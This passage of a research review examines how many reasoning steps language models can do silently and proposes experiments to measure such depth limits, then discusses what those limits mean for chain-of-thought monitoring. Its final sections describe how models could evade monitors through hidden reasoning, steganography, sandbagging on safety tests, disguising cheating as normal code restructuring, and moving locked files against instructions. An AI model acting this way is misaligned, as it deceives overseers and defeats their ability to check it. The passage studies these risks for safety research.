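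When the middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, failed to choose "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. The planned word was mostly missing rather than late, so these failures don't seem to come from a shortage of layers. In a similar test, models below 14 billion parameters could subtract 4 dogs from 5 but did not apply the result to the grammar, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

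Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word and also earlier words in the line. When the researchers injected a chosen word in 25 other poems, the second line ended with it in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan this way.

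When writing couplets, the Qwen3 models mostly plan only forwards, preparing a rhyme without choosing earlier words to lead up to it. Strengthening the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models use that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their own rhymes. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any more likely than the original words did. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a few features seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night", though not whole lines.

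Models also differ in where they keep the plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a feature for words rhyming with "night" that is active at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active there, and changing Llama's state at the line break does not change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes and finds that information about the coming rhyme becomes readable at the line break as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. The probes do not show that the models use the information there.

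Planning a word eight tokens ahead doesn't require eight latent steps. The model may select the rhyme in a few steps at the line break, and later forward passes can retrieve it through attention. The distance in tokens shows how early the model selected the rhyme, not how many sequential steps it can complete in a single pass.

### The horizon within a chain of thought

The same distinction matters for planning inside a chain of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *The Depth Ceiling*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal states while it was still writing out its reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen 2.5-7B that they had trained on those tasks.

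In the Parity task, the model must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It goes through the list in its chain of thought and keeps count. Just after the second-to-last digit, the probe's accuracy was 51% for both models (guessing gives 50%). After the last digit, it rose to 97% for the specially trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. The probe results showed no sign that the models had worked out the answer even one digit early, although the whole list was in the prompt.

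On general knowledge questions, the probe detected hints of the answer in the first few tokens of the chain. But answers based on these hints were less accurate than those the model gave when told to answer immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore interpret the hints as a rough impression of the answer, not a finished plan. In some tasks, the early states also predicted the length of the chain, though this was partly because a longer list needs a longer chain.

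They conclude that the models have a myopic planning horizon. This describes what the models do in this setting, not how many latent steps they could take. A model that is about to count the next digit in writing gains little from counting it silently first. When the models had to answer Parity questions directly, they did only about as well as guessing. Parity only requires counting, which doesn't need many layers in principle, so the models more likely failed to learn a method than lacked depth.

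### Separate mechanisms in one stack of layers

The best argument for a shared mechanism is that different kinds of task seem to use the same internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in several prompts, and the model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. They also removed the ten strongest lens components at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest form of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Removing the components also reduced accuracy on school word problems much more when the model answered directly than when it used a chain of thought, and it had little effect on simple classification and multiple-choice questions. Silent reasoning about facts and numbers may therefore depend on a common store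 of intermediate results.

But the store does not seem to cover everything. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanges like the one with France worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens does not capture how it represents them. In another test, the model used the length of a line of text to decide where to break the next one. Changing the number in the lens changed the length the model gave when asked, but not where it broke the line, so the same information can evidently take different routes in one model.

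A shared store would also not imply the same number of steps in every domain. The lens typically shows about 25 active components at a time, which limits how much the model can hold at once but not how many operations it can perform in sequence. Those operations differ between domains, since addition combines parallel estimates, while a factual hop depends on where the second fact is stored. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. It climbs one level per layer and works on several stretches of the path in parallel. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that their models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and simple tasks, instead of acquiring one mechanism for all planning.

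The cases suggest separate mechanisms that share some parts and must all fit into the same stack of layers. Each domain would then have its own limit, though more layers could raise several of them at once. It is much less certain that the measured limits come from running out of layers. The chains that researchers have traced in commercial models have at most three operations, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi fail at depths well beyond that. At four steps, the small star-graph transformer spread its attention evenly over the branches, which suggests that it never learned a method for that depth. A network that ran out of layers partway along the right branch would probably have favoured that branch.

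## Experiments that would tell a general limit from a domain-specific one

Testing whether different domains share a limit requires keeping the model, the training and the chain of steps the same and changing only the domain. The experiment proposed below uses several parts of published studies, and the rest is untested.

### The closest existing experiments

*Beyond Language* (2026) uses a program to write each problem in six versions with exactly the same meaning, including English prose, Python code and mathematical notation. But every version states the conclusion, so researchers can use them to study how a model represents the reasoning, but not to test whether it can do the reasoning itself.

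*IsoSci* (2026) asks pairs of science questions from different fields that need the same steps but different knowledge. Replacing each fact or law in one solution with its counterpart must produce the other solution, and the two problems can't share any facts. The problems take three to five steps, too few to locate a limit that may lie between five and eight.

In the closest precedent, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained the same network designs on two tasks without a chain of thought. In Depo, the prompt lists links between up to 375 nodes, and the network has to name the node that comes *k* links after a given one. In Mano, the network has to evaluate expressions such as (*a* × *b*) + (*c* − *d*) modulo 23, with up to 16 operations. Both training sets mix all depths from one step to the maximum.

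Allen-Zhu also added Canon layers, small components that mix each token's internal state with those of its neighbours. They increased the depth models reached on Depo by 200–400%, but the length of the expressions models could solve on Mano by only about 30%. The gains would probably be more similar if a shortage of layers limited both tasks equally, so the difference is some evidence for separate limits. However, the tasks are not well matched. Mano's expressions can branch, so 16 operations may need far fewer than 16 sequential steps. Depo's prompts put the two ends of each link next to each other, which suits Canon layers.

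Allen-Zhu attributes most failures at complex reasoning to the training data, especially a lack of problems of intermediate difficulty, rather than to the architecture. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* suggests how an architectural change could still produce such a large gain. Most of the gain comes from Canon layers in the later parts of the network, which add less than 0.2% to the number of parameters and help the network learn one hop, then two, and so on, much faster. A new architecture can therefore raise a measured limit by making a method easier to learn, even if the old architecture could have carried out that method.

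### One chain in four forms

The example below has four steps. Each column contains the same two chains, with the lines in the same order.

| Graph | Code | Arithmetic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m > 4` | `m = 4` | `m = 9 + 6` | Mia uses locker 4. |
| `t > 7` | `t = 7` | `t = 8 + 5` | Tom uses locker 7. |
| `p > t` | `p = t` | `p = t + 9` | Pat uses Tom's locker. |
| `r > m` | `r = m` | `r = m + 3` | Ravi uses Mia's locker. |
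| `k > r` | `k = r` | `k = 1 - r` | Kim uses Ravi's locker. |
| `h > p` | `h = p` | `h = 3 - p` | Hal uses Pat's locker. |
| `b > h` | `b = h` | `b = h + 6` | Bea uses Hal's locker. |
| `w > k` | `w = k` | `w = k + 1` | Wes uses Kim's locker. |
| Where do the arrows from `w` end? | What is `w`? | What is `w`? | Which locker does Wes use? |

The answer is 4 in all four forms. In the first two, the chain runs from `w` to `k`, `r`, `m` and 4, and the facts follow the same path through people's names. In the arithmetic form, numbers wrap around after 9, so `m` is 5, `r` is 8, `k` is 3 and `w` is 4. The other chain leads to 7 in every form, and the model has to choose between 4 and 7, so a guess is right half the time.

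The full test would use two chains of 12 steps each, or 24 lines. The experimenter would change the depth by asking about a different name while keeping the lines the same. In the example, a question about `k` takes three steps and one about `r` takes two. The prompt length, the distractors and the number of choices stay the same at every depth. The wrong choice is always the value at the same step of the other chain, so for `k` in the arithmetic form the choices are 3 and 1.

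This graph is easier than a star graph because only one arrow leaves `w`. Adding a two-branch star graph as a fifth form would show how much this matters and link the results to those of Xu and colleagues.

### Changing one factor at a time

The arithmetic form requires a lookup and a calculation at each step, while the others require only a lookup. Adding zero can separate the two, because a line like `w = k + 0` looks like a calculation but just passes on the value of `k`. If a network can do eight steps with zeros but four with other numbers, a calculation would take about as much computation as a lookup, and arithmetic would have a lower limit than code only because each of its steps takes more computation.

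Experimenters can also vary retrieval independently of the domain. They could teach the network each link in a separate training document instead of putting the links in the prompt, then count only chains in which it can recall every link. Balesni and colleagues compared these two conditions for facts, but graph links and variable assignments can also be stored in the weights. If chains of stored graph links failed at the same depth as chains of stored facts, the cause would be storage, not the subject matter.

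Another factor is whether the network can combine steps in parallel. Single links are easy to join by pointer doubling, and a network could also follow a chain from both ends and meet in the middle. Joining takes more computation if each step is a list in which the network has to look up the current number. Take the lists A = [2, 0, 1] and B = [2, 1, 0], with positions counted from zero. If the starting number is 2, list A gives 1, and list B then gives 1. To join the lists in advance, the network would have to work out the whole combined list, [0, 2, 1].

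Joining steps in advance is easy when each list has three entries and probably impractical when it has a thousand. The starting number should come last in the prompt, so that the network can't track it through the lists as it reads. If the measured limit falls as the lists get longer, the network was probably joining steps in advance. If the limit barely changes, the network was more likely taking them one at a time. Longer lists also lengthen the prompt, so prompts with short lists would need irrelevant text to bring them to the same length.

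The same prompts can be used to test the effect of training depth. One network would train only on questions of a single depth, another on an even mix of depths, and a third on easy questions first and harder ones later. The third condition is necessary because simple mixing did not help the networks of Yao and colleagues.

Experiments should increase the amount of training data in fixed multiples until the network succeeds or the budget runs out. The variety of the data also matters. Lin and colleagues generated 25,000 arithmetic templates for each length from two to five steps. Their network failed even on the same templates with new variable names when each template had appeared with only one set of names, but it succeeded when each had appeared with two.

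Experiments that add layers to see whether the limit moves should also vary the training method, so that networks of each size have a fair chance of learning a way to solve the problems. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers on logic problems with a depth of up to six and tested them at depths of up to 12. Without an additional "corrective" part of the training objective, the deeper networks did no better than the one with eight layers. A test without that part could have wrongly suggested that the number of layers doesn't matter.

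Looped networks offer a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the number of passes without training new weights. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a looped network in which information can move along only one link of a graph per pass. Accuracy falls to chance once there is one pass fewer than the number of links. On another task, the accuracy of a similar network trained on depths of up to eight declines gradually and stays above 90% up to depth 14 if the network has enough passes. So an abrupt drop can come from a lack of sequential computation, but the absence of one doesn't show that the network had enough. Changing the number of passes and checking whether the drop moves is more informative than measuring how steep it is.

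### Training in one domain and testing in another

If a network uses the same method for arithmetic and factual questions, learning to do deep arithmetic should also make it better at deep factual questions. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea for problem length rather than depth. Six-layer networks trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits could not add longer ones. When the networks also trained on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as adding without carrying, they could often do the full addition at the greater length. Training on copying one of the numbers did not help, so exposure to long inputs was not the cause.

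Like the multiplication results, Cai and colleagues' results don't directly measure latent depth, and the tasks within each group were closely related. But their method suits this question well. Researchers could train a network on factual questions that take one to four steps and arithmetic problems that take one to eight, then test it on factual questions that take five to eight. Doubling the depth is sensible because Cai and colleagues found that transfer worked best when the lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

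Three other networks would provide the comparison. One would train on the same facts without any arithmetic. The next would also see the arithmetic prompts, but with questions that take only one step, to check whether the format and length of the prompts are enough. The last would train directly on facts with up to eight steps, to show the best result that one could expect. If *A* is the skill of the network that trains only on shallow facts, *T* the skill of the one that also learns deep arithmetic, and *D* the skill of the one that trains on deep facts, then

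transfer = (*T* − *A*) / (*D* − *A*).

If skill on deep facts were 0.1 at baseline, 0.5 after training on deep arithmetic and 0.9 after training on deep facts, transfer would be 0.5, meaning that arithmetic training gave half the benefit of fact training. The four forms give 12 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. Both directions are worth testing because arithmetic requires lookups, but the other forms don't require arithmetic.

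These networks should start from random weights. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from different points in its pretraining and found that the later versions could handle longer additions and mazes. A pretrained model may therefore already have a skill that the tasks share, in which case the test could not show whether that skill came from training on arithmetic.

Low transfer between domains would mean little if transfer within a domain were also low. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the parts of a network that account for its behaviour on one version of a task often don't do so for another version, although arithmetic did not show this problem. The experiment should therefore first measure transfer between two versions of a task with the same form, such as facts about lockers and facts about offices, and then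 compare transfer between domains with that result.

Strong transfer would be evidence of a shared method. Cai and colleagues found more transfer when two tasks relied on the same attention heads, and researchers could use patching to check whether the tasks here also share heads. Without transfer, the domains could still share a limit, because two separate methods may run out of layers at the same depth.

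### What the explanations predict

The table gives the predictions of four explanations for a failure at some depth.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What should raise the limit | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | forms with equally costly steps fail at the same depth | more layers or loops, once training works | a network with the same number of layers succeeds after a change in training |
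| Training fails to find the method | abrupt failure after training on a single depth, with large differences between runs | easier problems first, more data, more runs | a network taught every intermediate result still fails at the same depth |
| Failure of retrieval | only links stored in the weights cause early failure, whatever the domain | putting the links in the prompt | the model knows every link but fails at the same depth with the links in the prompt |
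| Unfamiliar format | the form already matters at one or two steps | worked examples, or practice on shallow questions | the limits don't change after such practice |

Each refutation applies only to a particular model and depth. The small star-graph transformer failed at four steps with two branches, then succeeded after its written steps were gradually removed. That refuted the first explanation for the failure, but the network may still be too shallow for ten steps. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. A network might lose two steps because its facts are in the wrong form, and then run out of layers three steps later.

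A general limit can appear at different numbers of steps in different domains. If a 12-layer network reached six steps in code and three in arithmetic, and an equally well-trained 24-layer network reached 12 and six, the number of layers would be limiting both domains, with each step of arithmetic using twice as many layers as a step of code. If the larger network reached 12 steps in code but still only three in arithmetic, something specific to arithmetic would be holding it back. The ratio between the domains' limits and how it changes as layers are added are therefore more informative than the limits themselves.

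A difficulty in training can be general as well. If every domain requires the network to find a whole method before it gets any reward, each could have a low discovery ceiling even if no two domains share a method. The same change in training, such as teaching easy questions first, would then affect the limit in every domain, but training in one domain would help little in another.

### Telling a ceiling from a slope

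The simplest curve without a ceiling is the one for independent steps that all succeed with the same probability *p*. If the model guesses whenever it loses its way, its skill at *k* steps is

skill(*k*) = *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.9, its skill at seven steps is 0.48, which with two choices means an accuracy of 74%.

To describe a ceiling, the formula needs a depth *c* beyond which steps become less reliable, with a new probability *q*:

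skill(*k*) = *p*^*c* × *q*^(*k* − *c*) for *k* > *c*.

If *q* equals *p*, there is no break. If *q* is zero, the model has a hard ceiling at *c*. A third possibility is that each step is slightly less reliable than the one before, which seems to describe Kimi's results on invented facts. If the first step succeeds with probability *p*, and each later step's probability is *r* times that of the previous one, then

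skill(*k*) = *p*^*k* × *r*^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2).

The table shows skill, as a percentage, for one example of each case.

| Steps | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step 90% reliable | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| First step 99% reliable, each later one 3% less so | 80 | 60 | 49 | 39 | 23 | 12 |
| 90% up to the seventh step, then 50% | 66 | 53 | 48 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| 90% up to the seventh step, then 0% | 66 | 53 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

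All four models have almost the same skill at seven steps, so a test at that depth alone could not distinguish them. The experiment should measure every depth from 1 to 12 and fit all three formulas to the whole curve. It has to include depths well beyond the suspected ceiling, because the curves differ most there.

A formula with a break will almost always fit slightly better than one without, since it has two more numbers to adjust. To check whether the improvement is real, a researcher could generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted smooth curve and count how often adding a break improves the fit at least as much by chance. The usual shortcut of comparing the improvement with a standard chi-squared distribution is unreliable here because *c* has no meaning if there is no break. The researcher should repeat the procedure with the gradually worsening curve, or they could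 mistake a gradual decline for a ceiling.

The same approach can compare domains by testing two versions of the formula, one that gives all four forms the same *c* and one that gives each form its own. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a study of how language models judge impossible and improbable events, uses a related method. It predicts whether each answer is correct, allowing for differences between models and between sentences, and tests whether including the task improves the prediction. Here, the prediction would have to allow for differences between prompts and training runs, because each prompt provides up to 12 questions. The predicted accuracy would also have to level off at 50%, since a model that guesses between two choices is right about half the time.

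If separate breaks fit no better than a shared one, the limit may still differ between domains, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The results should therefore include the range of differences between domains that the data allow. It would be reasonable to call the limit shared if that range extends less than one step in either direction, after adjusting for the computation each step requires.

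### How many questions and training runs

The number of questions depends on the weakest ability that the test should detect. Let *c* now be the chance of guessing correctly and *a* the accuracy to detect. The number of questions is roughly

*n* = [(*z*₁√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + *z*₂√(*a*(1 − *a*))) / (*a* − *c*)]².

The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, which is how often a guesser may pass. For the level of 0.00001 that Xu and colleagues use, it is 4.26. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is how often a model with the given ability should pass, and is 1.28 for 90%. A skill of 0.1 with two choices means an accuracy of 55%, so the calculation is

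*n* = [(4.26 × 0.500 + 1.28 × 0.497) / 0.05]² ≈ 3,060.

Correcting for the fact that the number of correct answers is always a whole number raises this to about 3,100. With only 100 questions, as in the tests of the OpenAI models, a model with this skill would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. Stronger abilities are much easier to detect.

| Skill to detect | Accuracy with two choices | Questions needed |
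|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | about 3,100 |
| 0.2 | 60% | about 770 |
| 0.3 | 65% | about 340 |
| 0.5 | 75% | about 120 |

The significance level could be less strict. Four forms at 12 depths require 48 tests, and dividing the conventional 5% among them gives a level of about 0.001 for each. About 1,900 questions per test would then be enough to detect a skill of 0.1. With ten answer choices, detecting the same skill would take only about 450 questions even at the strict level, because lucky guesses are rarer. But ten choices require ten chains, and the small transformer's results on star graphs show that breadth can itself cause failures.

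At 3,100 questions per test, the full set comes to 148,800 questions. Running them takes little compute because each answer is a single token. Training takes most of the compute, but extra questions can't replace extra training runs, because even a very precise measurement of one network doesn't show whether another with different starting weights would have found the method.

This variation can be large. Allen-Zhu reports that random starting weights and data order can change accuracy by two to four percentage points in networks pretrained on ordinary text. Cai and colleagues trained five networks on the same data for each group of tasks, and only some transferred well. Accuracy at the greater lengths also rose and fell during training, so the result depended partly on when training stopped.

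If one training run in five finds the method, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A claim that training can't find a method at some depth therefore needs many more than one run per condition. Experimenters should report the share of runs that succeeded at each depth as well as the average, since an average skill of 0.5 could come from two mediocre networks or from one that succeeded completely and one that failed.

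### Shortcuts and hidden reasoning

A shortcut can change the measured depth in one domain more than any real difference between domains. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o three-step arithmetic problems to solve directly. It got nearly all of them right when no line subtracted a variable, but about 30% when two lines did. It also did better on nine-step problems without such lines than on three-step problems with two of them. One could therefore conclude that GPT-4o handles nine steps or that it fails at three, depending on the problems chosen.

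The proposed arithmetic form includes lines such as `k = 1 - r` for this reason. In the example, simply adding up the numbers in the chain that leads to `w` gives 20, which wraps around to 0 and is neither of the choices. The share of such lines should be the same at every depth. Otherwise, deeper problems might be harder only because more of them block the shortcut.

Graph tasks have shortcuts too. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used pairs of graphs that differed only in how many links pointed to each of two candidate answers. This difference was irrelevant to the right answer, but it strongly affected the accuracy of models that answered directly. In the proposed graph, exactly one link points to each candidate. To check whether such cues affect the model, an experimenter could add an irrelevant link to one candidate and see whether the answers change.

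In code, a model could infer the answer from the position of a line, as the network that Wu and colleagues trained did. To prevent this, the numbers at the ends of the two chains are equally likely to come first, so choosing the one nearest the top is no better than guessing. The facts are invented, which avoids the long search for shared documents that Yang and colleagues needed for real facts.

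In arithmetic, there is also a risk that models recall memorized results. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) deals with this by redefining the operators in each school word problem, so that *a* + *b* might mean 2*a* + 3*b*. The structure of the solution stays the same, but an answer remembered from the original problem is wrong. The new definitions also make each step harder, so the results should be compared across depths rather than with results on ordinary arithmetic.

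Two checks would work in all four forms. The first is to delete one link from the middle of each chain. Accuracy should then fall to 50%, and any model that still does better must have another way to reach the answer. The second is to swap the numbers at the ends of the two chains, after which the answer should switch. In the arithmetic form, this means swapping the right-hand sides of the lines that begin the chains and recalculating the answer, because the later steps differ.

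Finally, the model must not write out or otherwise perform extra steps before it answers. Lin and colleagues counted only responses without written reasoning, and Yang and colleagues dropped responses that named the intermediate fact. If a model writes out its steps mainly on hard questions, excluding those responses leaves mostly easy questions and makes its score at great depths too high. It would be safer to allow a single output token or to count every response with written steps as a failure.

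With an open model, an experimenter can prove that no hidden reasoning took place by running one forward pass and reading the answer from the result. A looped model must also use the same number of passes at every depth. With a closed model, only the developer could confirm how many forward passes and loops the model ran before answering. Xu and colleagues set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none", but they had to rely on OpenAI's software to apply that setting. Outsiders could check that the service reports no reasoning tokens and that response times don't rise with depth.

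## What a depth limit would mean for chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads what a model writes while it reasons and flags anything suspicious. It cannot see latent reasoning. If experiments found a low depth limit in every domain, that would support the following argument for relying on such monitors:

1. Seriously harmful plans take many dependent steps.
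2. A model can take only a few dependent steps without writing.
3. So it has to write down part of any seriously harmful plan.
4. Monitors can understand what it writes.
5. So monitors can detect seriously harmful plans.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that current transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. But they don't claim that this guarantees detection, because the reasoning a model writes down may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. Xu and colleagues also think that depth limits would strengthen the case for monitoring, provided latent reasoning is shallow in other domains too.

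The argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety case with two parts. A developer would have to show, first, that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought and, second, that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities the chain of thought adds. Evidence about depth limits mainly helps with the first part.

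### Models that must write and models that tend to

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. The model may be unable to complete the task without writing out its reasoning, which they call necessity, or it may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity. A model that could multiply 12 by 34 silently may still write out the steps because it has learned to answer that way.

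A depth limit is evidence only that a model needs to write out its reasoning, not that it does so by habit. The distinction matters most if the model has a reason to hide something. Training can weaken the habit, and so can information that someone is reading, but neither directly gives the model the ability to reason without writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

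Monitors have already caught models that wrote things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this success comes from models needing to reason in text and how much from their tendency to do so. The success is therefore weak evidence for a depth limit, and monitoring could keep working for some time even if there were no limit. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether models can hide malicious reasoning on purpose, as Emmons and colleagues did in 2025.

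### How many steps harm takes

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms probably require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its weights to an outside server. But they call this an open question, and they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, particularly as people trust AI systems with more important tasks. A model that already controls something important may be able to do damage with a single command. In Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, some agents moved locked files against instructions, and most of these cases involved one latent step or none.

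The number of steps also depends on what the model has memorized. If many documents describe a plan, the model may be able to retrieve all of it at once, much as Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have memorized the answers to old competition problems.

How much a depth limit helps chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on whether anyone monitors the model's actions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that if no one does, a model could do harm in an obvious way that takes little reasoning. If a monitor also checks its actions, the model has to find a way that looks innocent, which will often take more planning. Monitoring actions therefore makes it more likely that a harmful plan is too long for the model to work out without writing it down.

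Some harmful behaviour takes little planning to disguise, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test or in safety research. A monitor that sees only the model's actions can hardly distinguish this from honest failure. On a multiple-choice question, sandbagging may take only one more step than answering honestly, because the model just has to pick a different option. A limit of five or seven steps would not protect against that.

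### Whether a limit would last

The measured ceilings depend heavily on training, and small networks searched much deeper in graphs after training on an even mix of depths. A discovery ceiling therefore can't support a safety case unless the developer shows that the model's actual training did not overcome it.

A company could unintentionally get around a depth limit by penalizing long chains of thought, which Korbak and colleagues mention developers might do. The penalty would reward a model for reaching the same answers with fewer written steps. Deng and colleagues did something similar when they taught models to multiply without writing out the work, by gradually removing the written steps during training. Measuring opaque serial depth would not reveal the change. Redwood Research notes that training a model to do several written steps in one forward pass leaves its depth the same, because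 it adds no layers.

A representational limit would be a firmer basis for chain-of-thought monitoring because it holds for any weights. But the known upper bounds for real models are in the thousands of small operations, far too high to rule out a 20-step plan.

Results for OpenAI's Astra suggest that silent reasoning can also improve quickly from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how hard a competition mathematics problem Astra could solve in a single forward pass. It reported the result as a time horizon, roughly how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. The horizon also doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps, since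 a problem with a short solution may still take a person half an hour if the right idea is hard to find.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rougher test that does count steps. The author gave models random chains of calculations and asked for only the final result. The chains Astra solved half the time were roughly four times as long as those that GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could solve. The author then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. In new versions designed to prevent this, all models did worse, but Astra still beat the others by a factor of about three. One of these versions uses only swaps, which a network can combine in parallel, so the length of the chain overstates the depth required. The test is informal, but its results make it risky to assume that GPT-5.4's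 limit of about seven steps on star graphs also applies to Astra.

The cause of the improvement affects whether the next models will improve as well. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but thinks a deeper architecture may have contributed significantly. OpenAI has stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Redwood points out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were.

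According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that monitoring could get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI is also quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to reason without a chain of thought. Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who are on opposite sides of the dispute over Astra, co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues (TNW, 2026).

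A newer OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026), partly supports both sides. It reports that models reason better without a chain of thought if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. If better text prediction is enough to improve reasoning without a chain of thought, companies will weaken the argument from depth limits just by building better models.

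### From one forward pass to a whole answer

Even a firm limit on each forward pass would not limit the number of steps in a whole answer, because every token the model writes can carry a result into the next pass. Suppose a plan takes *n* dependent steps and the model can do *d* of them in one pass. It then has to pass on an intermediate result through its text at least

⌈*n* / *d*⌉ − 1

times. For a plan of 20 steps and a limit of five, that is three times. With a limit of seven, it is twice. A monitor might therefore see only two or three of the 19 intermediate results, and they may not be the incriminating ones. The model could also put them in its final answer, its code or its commands, where a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss them.

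In principle, a model could hide the results in ordinary text, which is called steganography. A digit from 0 to 9 contains about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so four choices between two equally natural wordings would be enough to encode it. This works only if the model has learned a code that it can both write and read.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide difficult reasoning from a monitor. It gave Astra mathematics problems as secret side tasks during programming work, using only problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the side tasks every time. This is the best available evidence that a monitor can catch what Astra is doing when it needs its chain of thought. However, OpenAI had instructed the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in normal use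 wouldn't have instructions about what kind of hidden task to expect.

Opaque serial depth can't be evidence that people will understand a model's text, because the measure counts every token as readable. For the same reason, Redwood Research assigns a whole text answer the same depth as one forward pass, even if the model summarizes its work, saves notes as text or exchanges written messages with other agents.

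Some looped models could also carry hidden results from one token to the next without using text. A transformer stores information from earlier positions in a KV cache, which attention can read later. Geiping and colleagues describe a looped design in which different passes through the block share this storage. An early pass at one token can then read what a later pass stored at the previous token, which is not possible in an ordinary transformer, so the hidden chain of computation can grow with every token. The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's statements about Astra's depth do not rule out such a design, but this is speculation about how Astra works. If a model does share storage in this way, we could infer little from a limit on loops per token about how much hidden reasoning fits into an answer.

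### Written reasoning that is hard to read

Korbak and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable because models learn to write from human text. They warn that this may change if companies greatly expand reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers whether or not people can follow its reasoning. UK AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models. Its reasoning is still generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases.

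Clear wording can also be misleading. OpenAI gave models programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing the restriction, while Astra often presented it as normal code restructuring. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but it may mislead a monitor just as much.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between upper and lower case. When its chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can control the form of its reasoning may also be able to control what its reasoning reveals. This is separate from depth, because a model that can't do seven steps silently could still write them in a way that misleads a reader.

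Finally, a depth limit helps overseers only if they receive the reasoning the model writes. Outsiders usually see only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

### Replies from defenders of monitoring

Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a valuable extra layer of safety even if it leaves out much of the model's reasoning. Most defenders of monitoring don't claim that it catches everything. A monitor that raises many false alarms can also be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

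Defenders also argue that ordinary training gives models little incentive to hide their thoughts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that training in effect searches for the chains of thought that most help a model reach a good answer, so they should contain useful information about how it got there. This argument is about a model's propensity to hide its reasoning, so it doesn't depend on a depth limit. It is less reliable if a model has learned that someone monitors its reasoning.

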